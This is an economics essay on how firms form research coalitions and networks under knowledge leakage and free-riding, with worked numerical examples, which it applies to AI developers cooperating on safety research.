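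This can be tested with customer records. If a developer raises its price and more than about four fifths of the lost business goes to its rivals, the model predicts that five equal developers would not all join a coalition for research that cuts their costs. A programmer who already relies on an AI tool would probably switch to another one, which suggests a high s. The value may be lower where customers are companies still deciding whether to automate a task, because they might drop the project instead. The prediction could therefore differ between coding tools and customer service.

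Outages and temporary withdrawals of a model also help in estimating s, because they push customers away for reasons unrelated to the quality of rival products. Counting cancelled subscriptions would miss much of the switching, since a business with accounts at several developers can move its work without closing any of them. Changes in market share after one developer cuts its price are better evidence of s than market shares alone. Two developers can each hold half a market because their products are interchangeable or because each serves customers that the other cannot.

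If rivals quickly match a developer's price cut, their products probably compete closely. But prices can also fall together without any developer responding to another, because cheaper computing lowers everyone's costs at about the same time.

Benchmark scores roughly indicate what customers could switch to. By Raschka's and Barry's estimates, the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about three months overall and by about twice as long on cybersecurity tasks. Many customers could therefore get similar general performance elsewhere, while those that need a specialized skill have fewer alternatives. Even customers with good alternatives may not switch, because changing developers can mean rewriting software, repeating security checks and retraining staff.

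### Whether safety research is part of the product

Research that makes an AI model cheaper to run or better at programming fits Bloch's model well, because a rival that learns the method can use it to win customers. Some safety research may prevent a disaster without making the AI model more attractive to buyers. Examples include a better test for whether the model would help someone build a weapon, or a way to detect hidden aims. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes safety as something laboratories may sacrifice to release the next product sooner, which suggests that customers do not fully pay for it.

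Distance between the research and the product is not enough by itself to bring every firm into the coalition. In the example with eight firms, identical products and A = 50, suppose each unit of shared know-how lowers costs by only a tenth as much as before. Admitting the eighth firm then reduces each of the seven members' profit by about 0.6 instead of 7.5. They still refuse, because the benefit they get from the newcomer has shrunk along with the harm. But they would now admit it if doing so brought each of them some other benefit worth more than 0.6.

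Safety research could provide that benefit, because one developer's accident can hurt the others. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, the leader and the follower bear the same damage if the leader's system is unsafe. More safety research before release makes that damage less likely, so each developer has a reason to want its rivals to have good safety methods. But according to the paper, cooperation can also raise the total expected damage if it speeds up the race and the developers do not pay for the added risk.

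The main objection is that safety is itself a selling point. A bank that lets a model handle customer accounts wants assurance that outsiders cannot trick it into revealing account details. A hospital wants a model that indicates when its answers are uncertain. A developer with better methods for these problems can win such customers, and would lose that advantage by sharing the methods. As in the economic model of Bourreau and colleagues, the shared work would make the members' products more alike.

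This objection applies to some safety research much more than to the rest. Protection against manipulation and false answers affects what customers get every day, so developers have nearly as much reason to withhold it from rivals as any other improvement. Tests for rare catastrophes affect few purchases, unless buyers or regulators start to demand the results. Developers could share only those tests, losing some of the benefits of cooperation but having less reason to exclude a rival from the coalition.

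## How leaking results lead firms to stay outside

When know-how stays inside a coalition, outside firms usually want to join and members often refuse them. Leaks weaken both the outsiders' wish to join and the members' reason to refuse, so the coalition's size depends on how much know-how leaks.

### When part of the research leaks

In *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, Poyago-Theotoky (1995) studies a coalition whose members share all their results with one another, while outsiders receive only a fraction β. In *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, Heumesser (2008) sets out the model to ask whether countries would pool their Earth observation data.

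Research costs money in this model. A firm that wants to cut its unit cost by z pays γz²/2, so each further cut costs more than the last. Suppose that k of the N firms belong to the coalition, that each member's own research is worth a cut of z, and that each outsider's is worth a cut of y. If unit costs start at c₀, they become

member: c₀ − kz − β(N − k)y

outsider: c₀ − y − β(N − k − 1)y − βkz

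A member therefore gets the full results of all k members and a share β of the outsiders' results. An outsider gets its own results in full and a share β of everyone else's. Members choose z to maximize their joint profit, each outsider chooses y to maximize its own, and then all firms compete on quantity.

The earlier threshold still applies: a coalition's research helps outsiders only if β is above k/(k + 1). An outsider is in effect a coalition of one, so its research helps other firms only if β is above 1/2. These two thresholds give Poyago-Theotoky's three ranges:

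- If β is at most 0.5, research by members harms outsiders, and research by outsiders harms members. A firm that loses sales has less to gain from a lower unit cost, so each side does less research when the other does more.
- If β is between 0.5 and k/(k + 1), outsiders' research helps members, but members' research still harms outsiders.
- If β is above k/(k + 1), each side's research helps the other, and each does more when the other does more.

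Members admit firms until one more would lower their own profit, which Poyago-Theotoky calls an entry-blocking equilibrium. The results below come from a simulation with ten firms, an initial unit cost of 50 and γ = 50, in which buyers stop buying at a price of 300.

| Share that leaks (β) | Members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 725 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 578 | 423 |
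| 0.7 | 6 | 550 | 489 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 541 | 502 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 534 | 517 |
| 1 | 10 | 534 | – |

When nothing leaks, a seventh member would reduce the other six members' profit from 725 to 692, so they refuse it. When leakage (β) is 0.7, admitting it would reduce each member's profit by less than 0.1, and at 0.8 they admit it. Poyago-Theotoky's optimum includes all ten firms at every level of leakage, so in this simulation the members admit too few firms unless nearly everything leaks.

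The ten members in the last row are misleading, though, because the entry-blocking test checks only whether members would admit another firm. When β = 1, a coalition of nine would admit the tenth firm, but that firm earns 546 outside and would earn 534 inside, so it would not join. If members can leave while the others stay together, no coalition of more than three of the ten firms is stable.

At β = 0.95, by contrast, all ten firms stay together, because each earns 534 and would earn 532 if it left. The all-firm coalition therefore needs enough leakage that members accept newcomers, but not so much that outsiders no longer want to join. The 2008 chapter *Spillovers, Stable R&D Cooperations, and Social Welfare* similarly finds that the size of a stable coalition varies a great deal with the amount and kind of leakage, the form of cooperation and the test of stability.

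### When sharing causes the leak

A firm can keep an in-house project fairly secret, but each partner it tells is another possible source of a leak. Atallah (2000), in *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures*, models this by assuming that outsiders learn only from what members share with one another. If members share everything, outsiders receive a fraction β of it.

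Suppose that each member's research is worth a cut of 1. If the k members share it, each of them gains a further cut of k − 1 from its partners, and each of the N − k outsiders gains βk. By the Cournot rule, sharing raises a member's output only if

β < (k − 1)(N − k + 1) / (k(N − k))

Atallah proves that members share everything when β is below this limit and nothing when it is above. In an industry of ten firms, the limit is about 0.56 for a coalition of two and 0.96 for one of five. For six or more members it is above 1, so members share everything however much leaks. Members of larger coalitions keep sharing at higher leakage because each learns from more partners and fewer outsiders benefit.

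In this model, a firm joins a coalition only if it wants to and the members agree. The coalition sizes for ten firms are given below, and the optimum counts buyers' gains as well as firms' profits.

| Share that leaks (β) | Members | Best size for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 6 | 8 or 9 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |

Up to β = 0.7, some outsiders want to join, but the members refuse them. As leakage rises, outsiders become stronger competitors even without joining, so admitting one harms the members less. At β = 1, the two members would like more partners, because a larger coalition could share its results profitably, but the other firms prefer to stay outside. The two members then share nothing and earn less than the outsiders.

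As leakage (β) rises, each member does less research, even while the coalition is growing, and each outsider does more. Atallah argues that this isn't free-riding in the usual sense, since outsiders use the leaked results to make their own research more worthwhile.

The best size is below ten at low leakage because members set their research budgets to maximize their joint profit. When little leaks, one firm's research mostly takes sales from the others, so members spend less on it. In a large coalition, this outweighs the benefit of having more firms share results. Poyago-Theotoky's optimum is always ten partly because, as Atallah points out, it is based only on the firms' profits.

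### When every firm learns the same amount

In the models above, members learn more than outsiders unless everything leaks. In a 2000 paper, Yi and Hyukseung Shin studied a different case, where a share β of each firm's research reaches every other firm, whether or not they belong to the same coalition. Joining therefore brings a firm no extra information.

Members, however, set their research budgets together. Each member counts the benefit of its research to its partners, so it spends more than a firm on its own, which ignores the benefit to others. Joining is worthwhile because the partners also spend more, but outsiders get the same results while spending less.

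Rahimi (2016), in *Three Essays on Research Joint Ventures, Coordination Costs and Environmental R&D*, calculates profits in a model of this type. With five firms and β = 2/3, they are:

| Coalitions | Profit of each firm in the largest coalition | Profit of each firm in a second coalition | Profit of each firm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, each alone | – | – | 16.22 |
| 2, with three alone | 16.32 | – | 16.54 |
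| 2 and 2, with one alone | 16.64 | 16.64 | 16.86 |
| 3, with two alone | 16.59 | – | 17.21 |
| 3 and 2 | 16.92 | 17.33 | – |
| 4, with one alone | 17.05 | – | 18.35 |
| All 5 | 17.73 | – | – |

Yi proves that profits in this kind of industry have three properties, all of which appear here. First, a firm that takes no part earns more when other firms combine into larger coalitions. For example, if a coalition of three admits a fourth firm, the profit of the firm left alone rises from 17.21 to 18.35. Second, a member of a small coalition earns more than a member of a large one, such as 17.33 in the pair against 16.92 in the coalition of three. Third, when a firm leaves its coalition for one at least as large, its former partners gain. If one of the pair joins the coalition of three, the other's profit rises from 17.33 to 18.35. All three effects were reversed when the pool of know-how was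 closed.

The all-firm coalition of five is therefore not stand-alone stable. A firm that left would earn 18.35 instead of 17.73 if the other four stayed together. A coalition of four is not stable either, because a firm that left it would earn 17.21 instead of 17.05. But a split into coalitions of three and two is stable. Leaving the three would cut a firm's profit from 16.92 to 16.86, and leaving the pair would cut it from 17.33 to 17.21.

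This result changes if membership is permanent. Suppose firms announce coalition sizes in turn, as in Bloch's game. With five firms, Rahimi's figures imply that the first firm proposes a coalition of all five. It would earn only 17.21 by staying alone, because the next firm would also stay alone and the last three would form a coalition. With six firms, the first firm does better by staying outside, because the other five then do best by forming one coalition. The firm outside earns 13.91 and each member earns 12.75, whereas each firm would earn 13.23 if all six joined. Moving first is valuable here because it lets a firm commit to staying outside.

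The benefit of joining is also so small that modest coordination costs can eliminate it. At the lowest positive cost level that Rahimi considers, if two of the five firms cooperate, they earn 15.68 each, less than the 16.22 they would earn if no firms cooperated. Members of larger coalitions don't earn more than 16.22 either, so no coalition forms.

Outsiders can also gain when leakage is low, but for a different reason. With β = 1/3 and no coordination costs, each of the five firms earns 13.09 in the all-firm coalition, and a firm that left would earn 13.82. Members of this coalition do less research than they would alone, because more than half the benefit of each result stays with the firm that found it, which uses it to compete against the others. An outsider gains from their restraint, much as it would if a cartel held back output. The two cases differ in their effect on buyers, whose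 gains fall from 239 to 198 when all five firms join at β = 1/3 but rise from 239 to 354 at β = 2/3.

All these firms are equally good at research. *The Burden of Excellence* (Hattori and Yoshikawa, 2025) shows how free-riding works when firms differ in ability. It models two rivals that can each spend money to expand the market for both. If their production costs are the same, the firm that is worse at expanding the market earns more, because its rival pays for most of the expansion.

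### An illustration with eight firms

A simpler game shows why free-riding keeps coalitions so small. It leaves out the product market and treats research as a pure public good, which everyone can use in full. Suppose that each of N firms receives

b·X − c·x²/2

where x is its own research, X is the total research of all the firms, b is the value to each firm of one unit of research, and c determines how fast the cost rises. A firm on its own does research until another unit would cost more than b, which gives x = b/c. A member of a coalition of k firms counts the benefit to all k of them, so it does k times as much.

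If there is only one coalition, total research is k² + N − k in units of b/c. After paying for research, in units of b²/c, the firms get

member: k²/2 + N − k

outsider: k² + N − k − 1/2

With eight firms, this gives:

| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 19.5 | 20 |
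| 7 | 25.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| All 8 | 32 | – | 64 |

In the coalition of eight, every firm gets more than four times what it would get if nobody cooperated. But a firm that left would get 49.5 instead of 32. A member of a coalition of four would also leave, because it would get 13.5 instead of 12. In a coalition of three, a member gets 9.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave.

The payoff from staying minus the payoff from leaving is −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2. This is negative for every k above 3, so the largest stable coalition has three firms. The total number of firms, N, doesn't affect this limit because a firm benefits equally from the other outsiders' research whether or not it is a member. Poyago-Theotoky's ten-firm industry has the same limit at β = 1, even though its firms also compete for customers.

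The coalition fails to grow because how much research each member does depends on the coalition's size. When one of the eight firms leaves, it cuts its own research from 8 to 1, which saves it a lot of money. The other seven each cut theirs only from 8 to 7.

### Several coalitions and the membership rule

Allowing several coalitions increases the amount of research. In the illustration, eight firms can form coalitions of three, three and two, which together do 22 units of research, compared with 14 if only one coalition of three forms. No firm gains by leaving its coalition or by moving to another. But 22 units is only about a third of what all eight firms would do in a single coalition.

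The effect of the membership rule is easier to see with seven firms. Suppose six form two coalitions of three and one stays alone. The lone firm gets 18.5, and each of the others gets 14.5. Any of the six would like to join the lone firm, because in a coalition of two it would do less research and get 15. But the lone firm's payoff would fall to 15, because it would have to do more research while the coalition that lost a member would do less.

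The right to refuse new members protects the large coalitions in this example, because it stops their members from moving to smaller ones. Under exclusive membership, the lone firm refuses to let a member of a coalition of three join it, so both coalitions of three survive. Under open membership it can't refuse, so the industry ends up with coalitions of three, two and two, and total research falls from 19 to 17.

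Yi also finds that when leakage is high, exclusive membership supports larger coalitions and more research than open membership does, the reverse of the result for a closed pool of know-how. In this version of exclusive membership, all firms simultaneously name the partners they want, and only firms with identical lists form a coalition. A firm acting alone can therefore leave its coalition but can't join another unless that coalition's members agree. According to Heumesser, an arrangement is then an equilibrium if all its coalitions are stand-alone stable.

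Open membership also requires that no firm wants to move to another coalition. Firms leave large coalitions for small ones, so the coalitions tend to end up nearly equal in size. With five or more firms, there may be no stable arrangement unless profits meet an additional condition. In one of Yi and Shin's examples, five firms keep moving among three arrangements: a coalition of three and a coalition of two, a coalition of three and two single firms, and two pairs and one single firm.

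Yi and Shin simulated industries of up to nine firms with β at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With five or more firms, the all-firm coalition was not an equilibrium at any of these levels under either rule, although it would have been best for society. A higher β allowed somewhat larger coalitions. This is because firms that act alone do too little research when much of it leaks, so they gain more from setting budgets together.

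Whether members set their budgets together matters as much as whether they share results. Greenlee (2005), in *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures*, lets partners share research while each still maximizes its own profit. Contrary to Yi's result, large coalitions are then more profitable than small ones, because a member gets more results without having to spend more for its partners' benefit. When coalitions can limit their membership, no more than three form over much of the range of leakage.

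*Competing R&D joint ventures in Cournot oligopoly with spillovers* (Tesoriere, 2015) finds that the best number of competing coalitions depends on whether cooperation brings synergies among the members, and on whether the aim is to raise firms' profits, buyers' gains or the two combined. An authority that wants lower prices may therefore prefer a different number of coalitions than the industry does.

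### Telling exclusion from free-riding

A coalition that contains only part of an industry could have formed in either way. Atallah cites a study by Kathryn Combs of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which included a whole industry. That fits members refusing newcomers as well as it fits outsiders declining to join. The models predict different things about everything else:

| | Members refuse newcomers | Outsiders decline to join |
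|---|---|---|
| Results that reach outsiders | Few or none | Most or all |
| When the coalition grows, outsiders | Lose profit | Gain profit |
| Higher profit goes to | Members | Outsiders |
| Open membership leads to | One coalition of all firms, if they are identical | Smaller coalitions than exclusive membership |
| Main loss to society | Excluded firms keep higher costs | Firms do too little research |

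Applications and invitations are the most direct evidence of why firms stay outside a coalition. If members exclude rivals, some firms should have applied and been refused, or gone to court over the refusal, whereas if outsiders are free-riding, some should have turned down invitations. Outsiders' share prices could also help. If an outsider's shares fall when investors expect a coalition to expand, they probably think the firm will face stronger rivals, while a rise suggests that they expect it to benefit from the coalition's research.

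Outsiders that benefit from leaked results are not necessarily free-riding. Atallah cites evidence that firms outside SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, benefited from its work. But an outsider may receive the results too late to match the members' products. In the ten-firm simulations of Poyago-Theotoky and Atallah, outsiders still want to join when 70 percent of the research leaks, and the members still turn them away. Free-riding becomes the main reason firms stay outside only when nearly all the results reach outsiders, as happens when a coalition deliberately publishes them, or when members get no better access than outsiders.

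## Payments, linked benefits and entry conditions that enlarge a coalition

The way to enlarge a coalition depends on why firms are outside it. If the members refuse a rival, admitting it has to become worth more to them, whereas if outsiders prefer to wait for free results, joining has to become worth more to the outsiders. Side payments, meaning money that firms pay one another to make a membership decision worthwhile, would come from the excluded firm in the first case and go to the free-rider in the second.

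### Admission fees

A fee can get an excluded firm admitted only if that firm gains more than the existing members lose in total. In the eight-firm example with A = 50, suppose the six members offer one place for sale to the two firms they had refused. Before the fee, the buyer's profit would rise by 39.3, to 49.0, and the six members would lose 9.4 in total, so any fee between 9.4 and 39.3 would leave both sides better off. The place might sell for even more, because if one outsider refused it, the other might buy it, and the first would then earn only 1.0.

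No fee can bring in the eighth firm, however, because it would gain 40.5 by joining while the other seven would lose 52.3. The eight firms' combined earnings would fall from about 344 to about 332. Costs are lowest when everyone joins, but the last firm then expands its output from 1 to 6.4, the price falls from 10.0 to 8.4, and buyers end up with more than the whole gain.

A larger market can reverse this. In Yi's model, the firms' combined profit is highest with every firm inside only if

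A ≥ (N³ − 2N² − 7N + 8)/4

which is 12 for five firms, 84 for eight and 184.5 for ten. With eight firms and A = 100, the last firm would gain 101.0 and the others would lose 95.5, so a fee of 98 would bring it in. In a big market an excluded firm sells a lot despite its high costs, and lowering those costs saves more.

Payments can also reduce cooperation. Yi finds that combined profit is often highest when one coalition contains more than three quarters of the firms and each of the others stands alone. In the split of six and two, the six would gain 19.3 in total if the pair stopped sharing its know-how, and the pair would lose only 8.5. The six could therefore pay the pair to break up. A competition authority that permits admission fees would have to watch for such payments.

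Fees are also a legitimate way for latecomers to repay early members for their investments. But Yi points out that a large coalition has reason to charge more than that repayment requires, particularly to small firms. When American chipmakers founded the SEMATECH consortium in 1988, each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million therefore paid 5 percent, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 percent, and small firms complained of discrimination.

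### Paying free-riders to join

Free-riding is harder to prevent with payments. In the earlier example, where eight firms produce research that everyone can use, a coalition of three gives each member 9.5 and each outsider 13.5. If a fourth firm joined, every member would get 12. The original three would gain 7.5 in total, so they could easily compensate the newcomer for its loss of 1.5.

But each of the original three members could then get 13.5 by leaving. Keeping all four in would take at least 4 × 13.5, or 54, and they have only 48 between them, so no division of the money would keep them all in. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, therefore note that members who pay others to join must themselves be committed to staying.

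Payments among members can make a full coalition less stable. *Overlapping International Environmental R&D Agreements with Transaction Costs* (Silva and Yamaguchi, 2018) models countries that cooperate on carbon capture technology. Partners learn from one another, and every country benefits from the lower emissions. Without payments, a country left outside a partnership of two does worse than the partners because it misses the shared know-how. With payments, each partner considers the value of its research to the other and does more research. The outsider then benefits so much from the lower emissions that it does better than the partners, so an agreement among all countries is no longer stable.

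### Linking research to a members-only benefit

In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco proposed tying an agreement that suffers from free-riding to another that is profitable and stable, which economists call issue linkage. For instance, a country that refused to cut pollution would lose access to joint technology research. A research coalition could do the same by publishing its results but reserving some other benefit for members.

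Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, give the condition for such a link to hold a coalition of k members together:

Q(k − 1) − P(k) ≤ E(k)

Here P(k) is what a member gets from the open research, Q(k − 1) is what it would get from that research after leaving, and E(k) is the members-only benefit it would lose. The left side is the gain from free-riding. In the eight-firm illustration it equals (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which rises quickly with membership.

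| Members | Gain from free-riding | Benefit lost, if it is worth 18 to every member | Benefit lost, if members split a total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 18 | 12 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 18 | 10 |
| 7 | 12 | 18 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 18 | 7.5 |

If a database that each member can use in full were worth 18 to every firm regardless of how many belong, all eight firms would stay in the coalition. A fixed supply of computing time, split equally, would keep only six. Linking fails beyond six because each member's benefit shrinks as free-riding becomes more tempting. Carraro and Marchiori also prove that a linked coalition can never be larger than the one the members-only benefit would support alone.

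If the benefit is an advantage over competitors, such as lower production costs, the members may stop admitting firms while others still want to join. Carraro and Siniscalco show that this can divide an industry into members, firms that want to join but cannot, and free-riders that would refuse an invitation. In that case, the link reduces free-riding but excludes some willing firms.

Linkage can also be used to discourage a research coalition from excluding newcomers. Heumesser suggests linking the research to a trade agreement that opens a new market to existing members, to compensate them for each newcomer they admit. But if the newcomers also enter that market, competition there reduces the compensation, and the coalition may stop growing sooner.

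Firms also have to want the link. Carraro and Marchiori assume that everyone must approve it and that each player votes for it only if its worst result with the link beats its best result without. In the usual case, where outsiders do better than members, a current free-rider must get more from the open research inside the larger coalition than it gets outside the smaller one. An outsider to the coalition of three gets 13.5, so it would reject a link that produced a coalition of four, whose members get 12, but might accept one that produced a coalition of five, whose members get 15.5. Its gain must also exceed any loss it suffers because the link reduces the number of firms in the members-only agreement.

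Finally, the members must be willing to cut off a firm that leaves. When the benefit is a closed pool of know-how, they often will, because they earn more with one rival shut out. Carraro and Siniscalco observe that trade sanctions are less credible because they can also hurt the countries that impose them.

### Agreements that wait for enough members

Many international treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. This addresses free-riding by making each signature decisive. Suppose the eight firms in the illustration agree to do joint research only if all eight sign. A firm then gets 32 if it signs and 7.5 if it refuses, because its refusal means nobody cooperates. Without this condition, it could refuse and get 49.5 from the work of the other seven.

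A lower minimum lets some firms free-ride. If six signatures are enough, each of the six signers gets 20 and each of the two other firms gets 37.5. No signer wants to withdraw, because the agreement would lapse and the signer's payoff would fall to 7.5, but every firm would rather be one of the two outside. The agreement takes effect without a seventh signature, so no firm has a reason to add one. Firms that expect to be outside will also argue for a low minimum. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009), the players choose the minimum themselves before deciding whether to sign, and the result is a coalition of only some of them, held together by the minimum.

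The members may not carry out the threat to dissolve. If one of the eight leaves, the other seven can get 25.5 each by carrying on and only 7.5 each by dissolving the agreement. They would prefer to rewrite it, and a firm that foresees this will leave. A clause that only sets when the agreement starts does not deter later departures. To deter them, the contract would also have to end the agreement when membership falls below the minimum, and the members would have to find it hard to sign a new one.

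But the seven might not stay together even if they wanted to. One firm would gain by leaving the coalition of seven, and another by leaving the coalition of six. The remaining five would stay, because another departure would lead to more until only three remained, and every firm would be worse off, including the one that started it. The first firm to leave the coalition of eight would therefore end up with 27.5, less than the 32 it had as a member. If firms think this far ahead, all eight stay without any clause. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise report that farsighted players can sustain a coalition of everyone. The result is fragile, however, because the same reasoning would keep all the firms together in an industry of five, but not in one of six or seven.

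If every firm must sign, each can hold out for a special payment. A minimum membership also does little to prevent exclusion when the members set it, since they can choose a number that leaves their rivals out. A regulator could set the minimum instead. In the example with A = 50, six of the eight firms would exclude the other two if they were free to do so. If the regulator approved only a coalition of all eight, the six would get 41.5 each with everyone inside and 32.1 each with no coalition, so they would admit the other two.

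### Subsidies and government pressure

Yi and Shin argue that governments should subsidize consortia for basic research whose results spread widely, because the money would draw in firms that would otherwise free-ride. The subsidy has to depend on membership. In the public-good illustration, a subsidy that cut research costs equally for every firm would increase research but leave the largest stable coalition at three, since that limit does not depend on cost. To keep all eight firms in the coalition, a government would have to pay each member 17.5, or 140 in total. Excluding the subsidy, the firms' combined payoff would rise from 96 with a coalition of three to 256 with all eight.

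A government could also subsidize a firm's entry when the firm cannot pay enough to compensate the existing members. With A = 50, the eighth firm can pay at most 40.5, but the other seven need 52.3 to admit it. A government contribution of about 12 would close the gap, and buyers would gain about 79 from the lower price.

These sums are easy only because the example supplies every number. *Spillovers, Stable R&D Cooperations, and Social Welfare* finds that the best coalition is rarely stable. This gives governments a reason to act, but according to the chapter, they need a great deal of information and could do harm without it. However, *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks* estimates that subsidizing particular collaborations can be more effective than subsidizing all of them equally, with a gain to society of up to five times the cost.

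A government that controls something every firm wants may be able to enlarge a coalition without spending money. The Federal Communications Commission had not yet chosen a transmission system when it urged the three television ventures to form the "Grand Alliance". A venture that stayed out risked having developed a system that no broadcaster would use. The Commission's power to choose therefore worked much like a linked benefit, though the ventures may also have merged because each feared losing the contest. The merger united the bidders for the standard and did not have to include every maker of television sets.

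### Devices for an AI safety coalition

When any developer can read the safety research, an admission fee would only add a reason to stay outside the coalition. Members-only benefits are more promising, but they differ in how well they last as the coalition grows and in what happens when members withhold them.

Shared threat intelligence, such as reports of new ways to trick a model or steal its parameters, becomes more useful as developers join, because each brings reports of its own. Reports also lose value quickly, so a developer that left would soon notice the loss. But withholding a serious warning from an outsider could let an attacker take over the outsider's model and harm everyone, so members would probably share the most important warnings with outsiders, which would weaken the incentive to join.

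Computing time avoids that problem because an outsider without it is no more dangerous than before. But if the supply is fixed, each member's share shrinks as the coalition grows, as in the table above, unless a government or the members add more computing time whenever a firm joins.

Access to tests falls between the two. A government laboratory might check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, using secret information that no company holds. Refusing to check an outsider's model could leave a dangerous one untested. The laboratory could instead run the basic test for everyone and give members faster service and more detailed results.

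Developers could also agree to take on their most expensive duties, such as paying for a joint research program, only if named rivals sign too. That would reassure a company that fears paying alone, but any of the named rivals could block the program by refusing to sign.

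## Two-firm partnerships and the networks they form

In the models of Bloch and Yi, each firm belongs to at most one coalition. Many real firms instead sign separate research agreements with several partners, which may have no agreement with one another. Goyal and Joshi (2000), in *Networks of Collaboration in Oligopoly*, give the example of the drug company Bayer, which collaborated with both Bristol-Myers and Hoechst in the late 1980s and 1990s, though those two did not collaborate with each other. Such agreements were becoming more common. In biotechnology, collaborations involving the world's largest firms rose from about 100 before 1987 to more than 150 in 1988–1991.

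A two-firm agreement is easier to arrange than a coalition because only two companies have to agree on the project, the budget and who owns the results. In Goyal and Joshi's model, neither company needs permission from its other partners, whereas the members of a coalition with exclusive membership can stop a fellow member from bringing in a rival.

Economists call each two-firm agreement a link, and all the links in an industry a network. A network is *pairwise stable* if no firm wants to cut a link and no two unlinked firms both want to form one. This definition reflects how contracts work, since one firm can end a partnership but both must agree to start one. Because the definition covers changes to only one link at a time, a pairwise stable network might still break up if several firms changed their links together. It still rules out most networks. Eight firms make 28 pairs, which can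 form more than 268 million networks, and in the simplest case only one of them is pairwise stable.

### Why free links connect everyone

Suppose that each link lowers both partners' unit costs by 1 and that forming it costs almost nothing. By the Cournot rule, each partner's output changes by the gain from its own lower cost minus the loss from the other's:

N/(N + 1) − 1/(N + 1) = (N − 1)/(N + 1)

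which is always positive. Every other firm faces two stronger rivals, so its output falls by 2/(N + 1). The partners have no reason to take that loss into account. Any two unlinked firms therefore gain by linking, and Goyal and Joshi prove that the only stable network is the complete one, in which every pair is linked.

The eight-firm industry with A = 50 shows how this undermines a closed coalition. Suppose each firm has one unit of its own know-how, and linked firms swap these units but don't pass on what they learned from others. If six firms are all linked to one another and the other two are linked to each other, costs and profits are the same as with coalitions of six and two. Each of the six earns 50.6, and each of the other two earns 9.7.

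As a group, the six would refuse the pair. But one of the six can raise its own profit to 62.2 by signing an agreement with one of the pair. Its partner's profit rises to 15.1, while the profit of each of the other five falls to 47.5. Those five then have the same reason to sign agreements of their own. Once all 12 possible links between the two groups exist, every firm earns 41.5, and the six have lost the advantage they would have kept by refusing together.

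The result holds only if firms don't pass one partner's know-how on to another. If they did, a single link would give the eighth firm everything the other seven knew, and they would refuse to link with it, just as a closed coalition refuses to admit it. Goyal and Joshi attribute the contrast with Bloch's result partly to this limit on sharing. A firm that wants many separate partnerships therefore needs contracts that keep each partner's results from reaching the others.

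Differences between products matter little when firms choose quantities. On the scale used earlier for Bloch's limit, a link between two of eight firms changes each partner's output by 2 + 5s, which is positive at every level of substitutability. The corresponding figure for admitting the eighth firm to a coalition was 2 − 7s, which can be negative.

Price competition with identical products has the opposite effect. A firm profits only if its costs are lower than everyone else's, and a link lowers both partners' costs equally. A firm with two partners might have the lowest costs in the industry, but its partners would earn nothing by helping it and would cut their links. If links have even a tiny cost, no firm forms any, although society would do best with at least two firms linked to all the others. If the products differ and every firm can still sell something, each link raises both partners'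 profits, and every pair links.

If only the firms with the lowest costs can win a patent race, the industry can divide into linked and unlinked firms even when links cost little. Goyal and Joshi find that, with four or more firms, a network is stable only if three or more firms are all linked to one another and the rest have no links. Three is the minimum because two outsiders could match a linked pair's costs by linking to each other. In a group of three, each member has two links, so an outsider that adds one link still has higher costs.

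These results concern firms that compete in a single market. Billand, Bravard and colleagues (2013), in *Networks of Collaboration in Multi-market Oligopolies*, find that when firms compete in several markets, a link in one can reduce a firm's profit in another, so some pairs may not link even when links cost nothing to form.

### When each link costs money

Real partnerships require staff, equipment and legal work, which we can model as a cost f that each partner pays per link. If a link raises a firm's output from q to q + g, its profit before this cost rises by g(2q + g), where g is (N − 1)/(N + 1). This gain is larger for a firm that already produces more, and each link a firm forms raises its output, so links bring increasing returns.

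It follows that two firms that each find one partnership worthwhile will also want to link with each other. A stable network can then contain only one group of linked firms, all linked to one another, and any other firms stand alone. Goyal and Joshi call this a *dominant group*. For eight firms with A = 50, their conditions give these sizes:

| Cost of a link to each partner (f) | Firms in the dominant group |
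|---|---|
| 2 | All 8 |
| 3 | 7 or 8 |
| 5 | 6, 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 5, 6 or 7 |
| 8 | 4, 5 or 6 |
| 9 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 9.5 | 3 or 4, or no links at all |
| 10 | No links at all |

A group can be too small to last because firms outside it still sell enough to make a link worth its cost. As the group grows, outsiders sell less, and at some point one more link would cost them more than it brings in. A group can also be too large to last, because the product's price falls so far that members no longer recover the cost of their links.

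Several group sizes are often stable at the same cost, and the firms are identical, so the model does not determine which firms end up outside the group. Goyal and Joshi conclude that firms have a reason to form links early.

Firms can also form more links than is good for them. At f = 5, a network in which all eight firms are linked to each other is stable, and each firm earns 41.5 before paying 35 for its seven links. That leaves 6.5, compared with 32.1 if no firm had any links. A firm that cut all its links while the other seven kept theirs would earn only 1.0. Buyers gain about 301 from the lower price, more than the 205 that the firms lose together.

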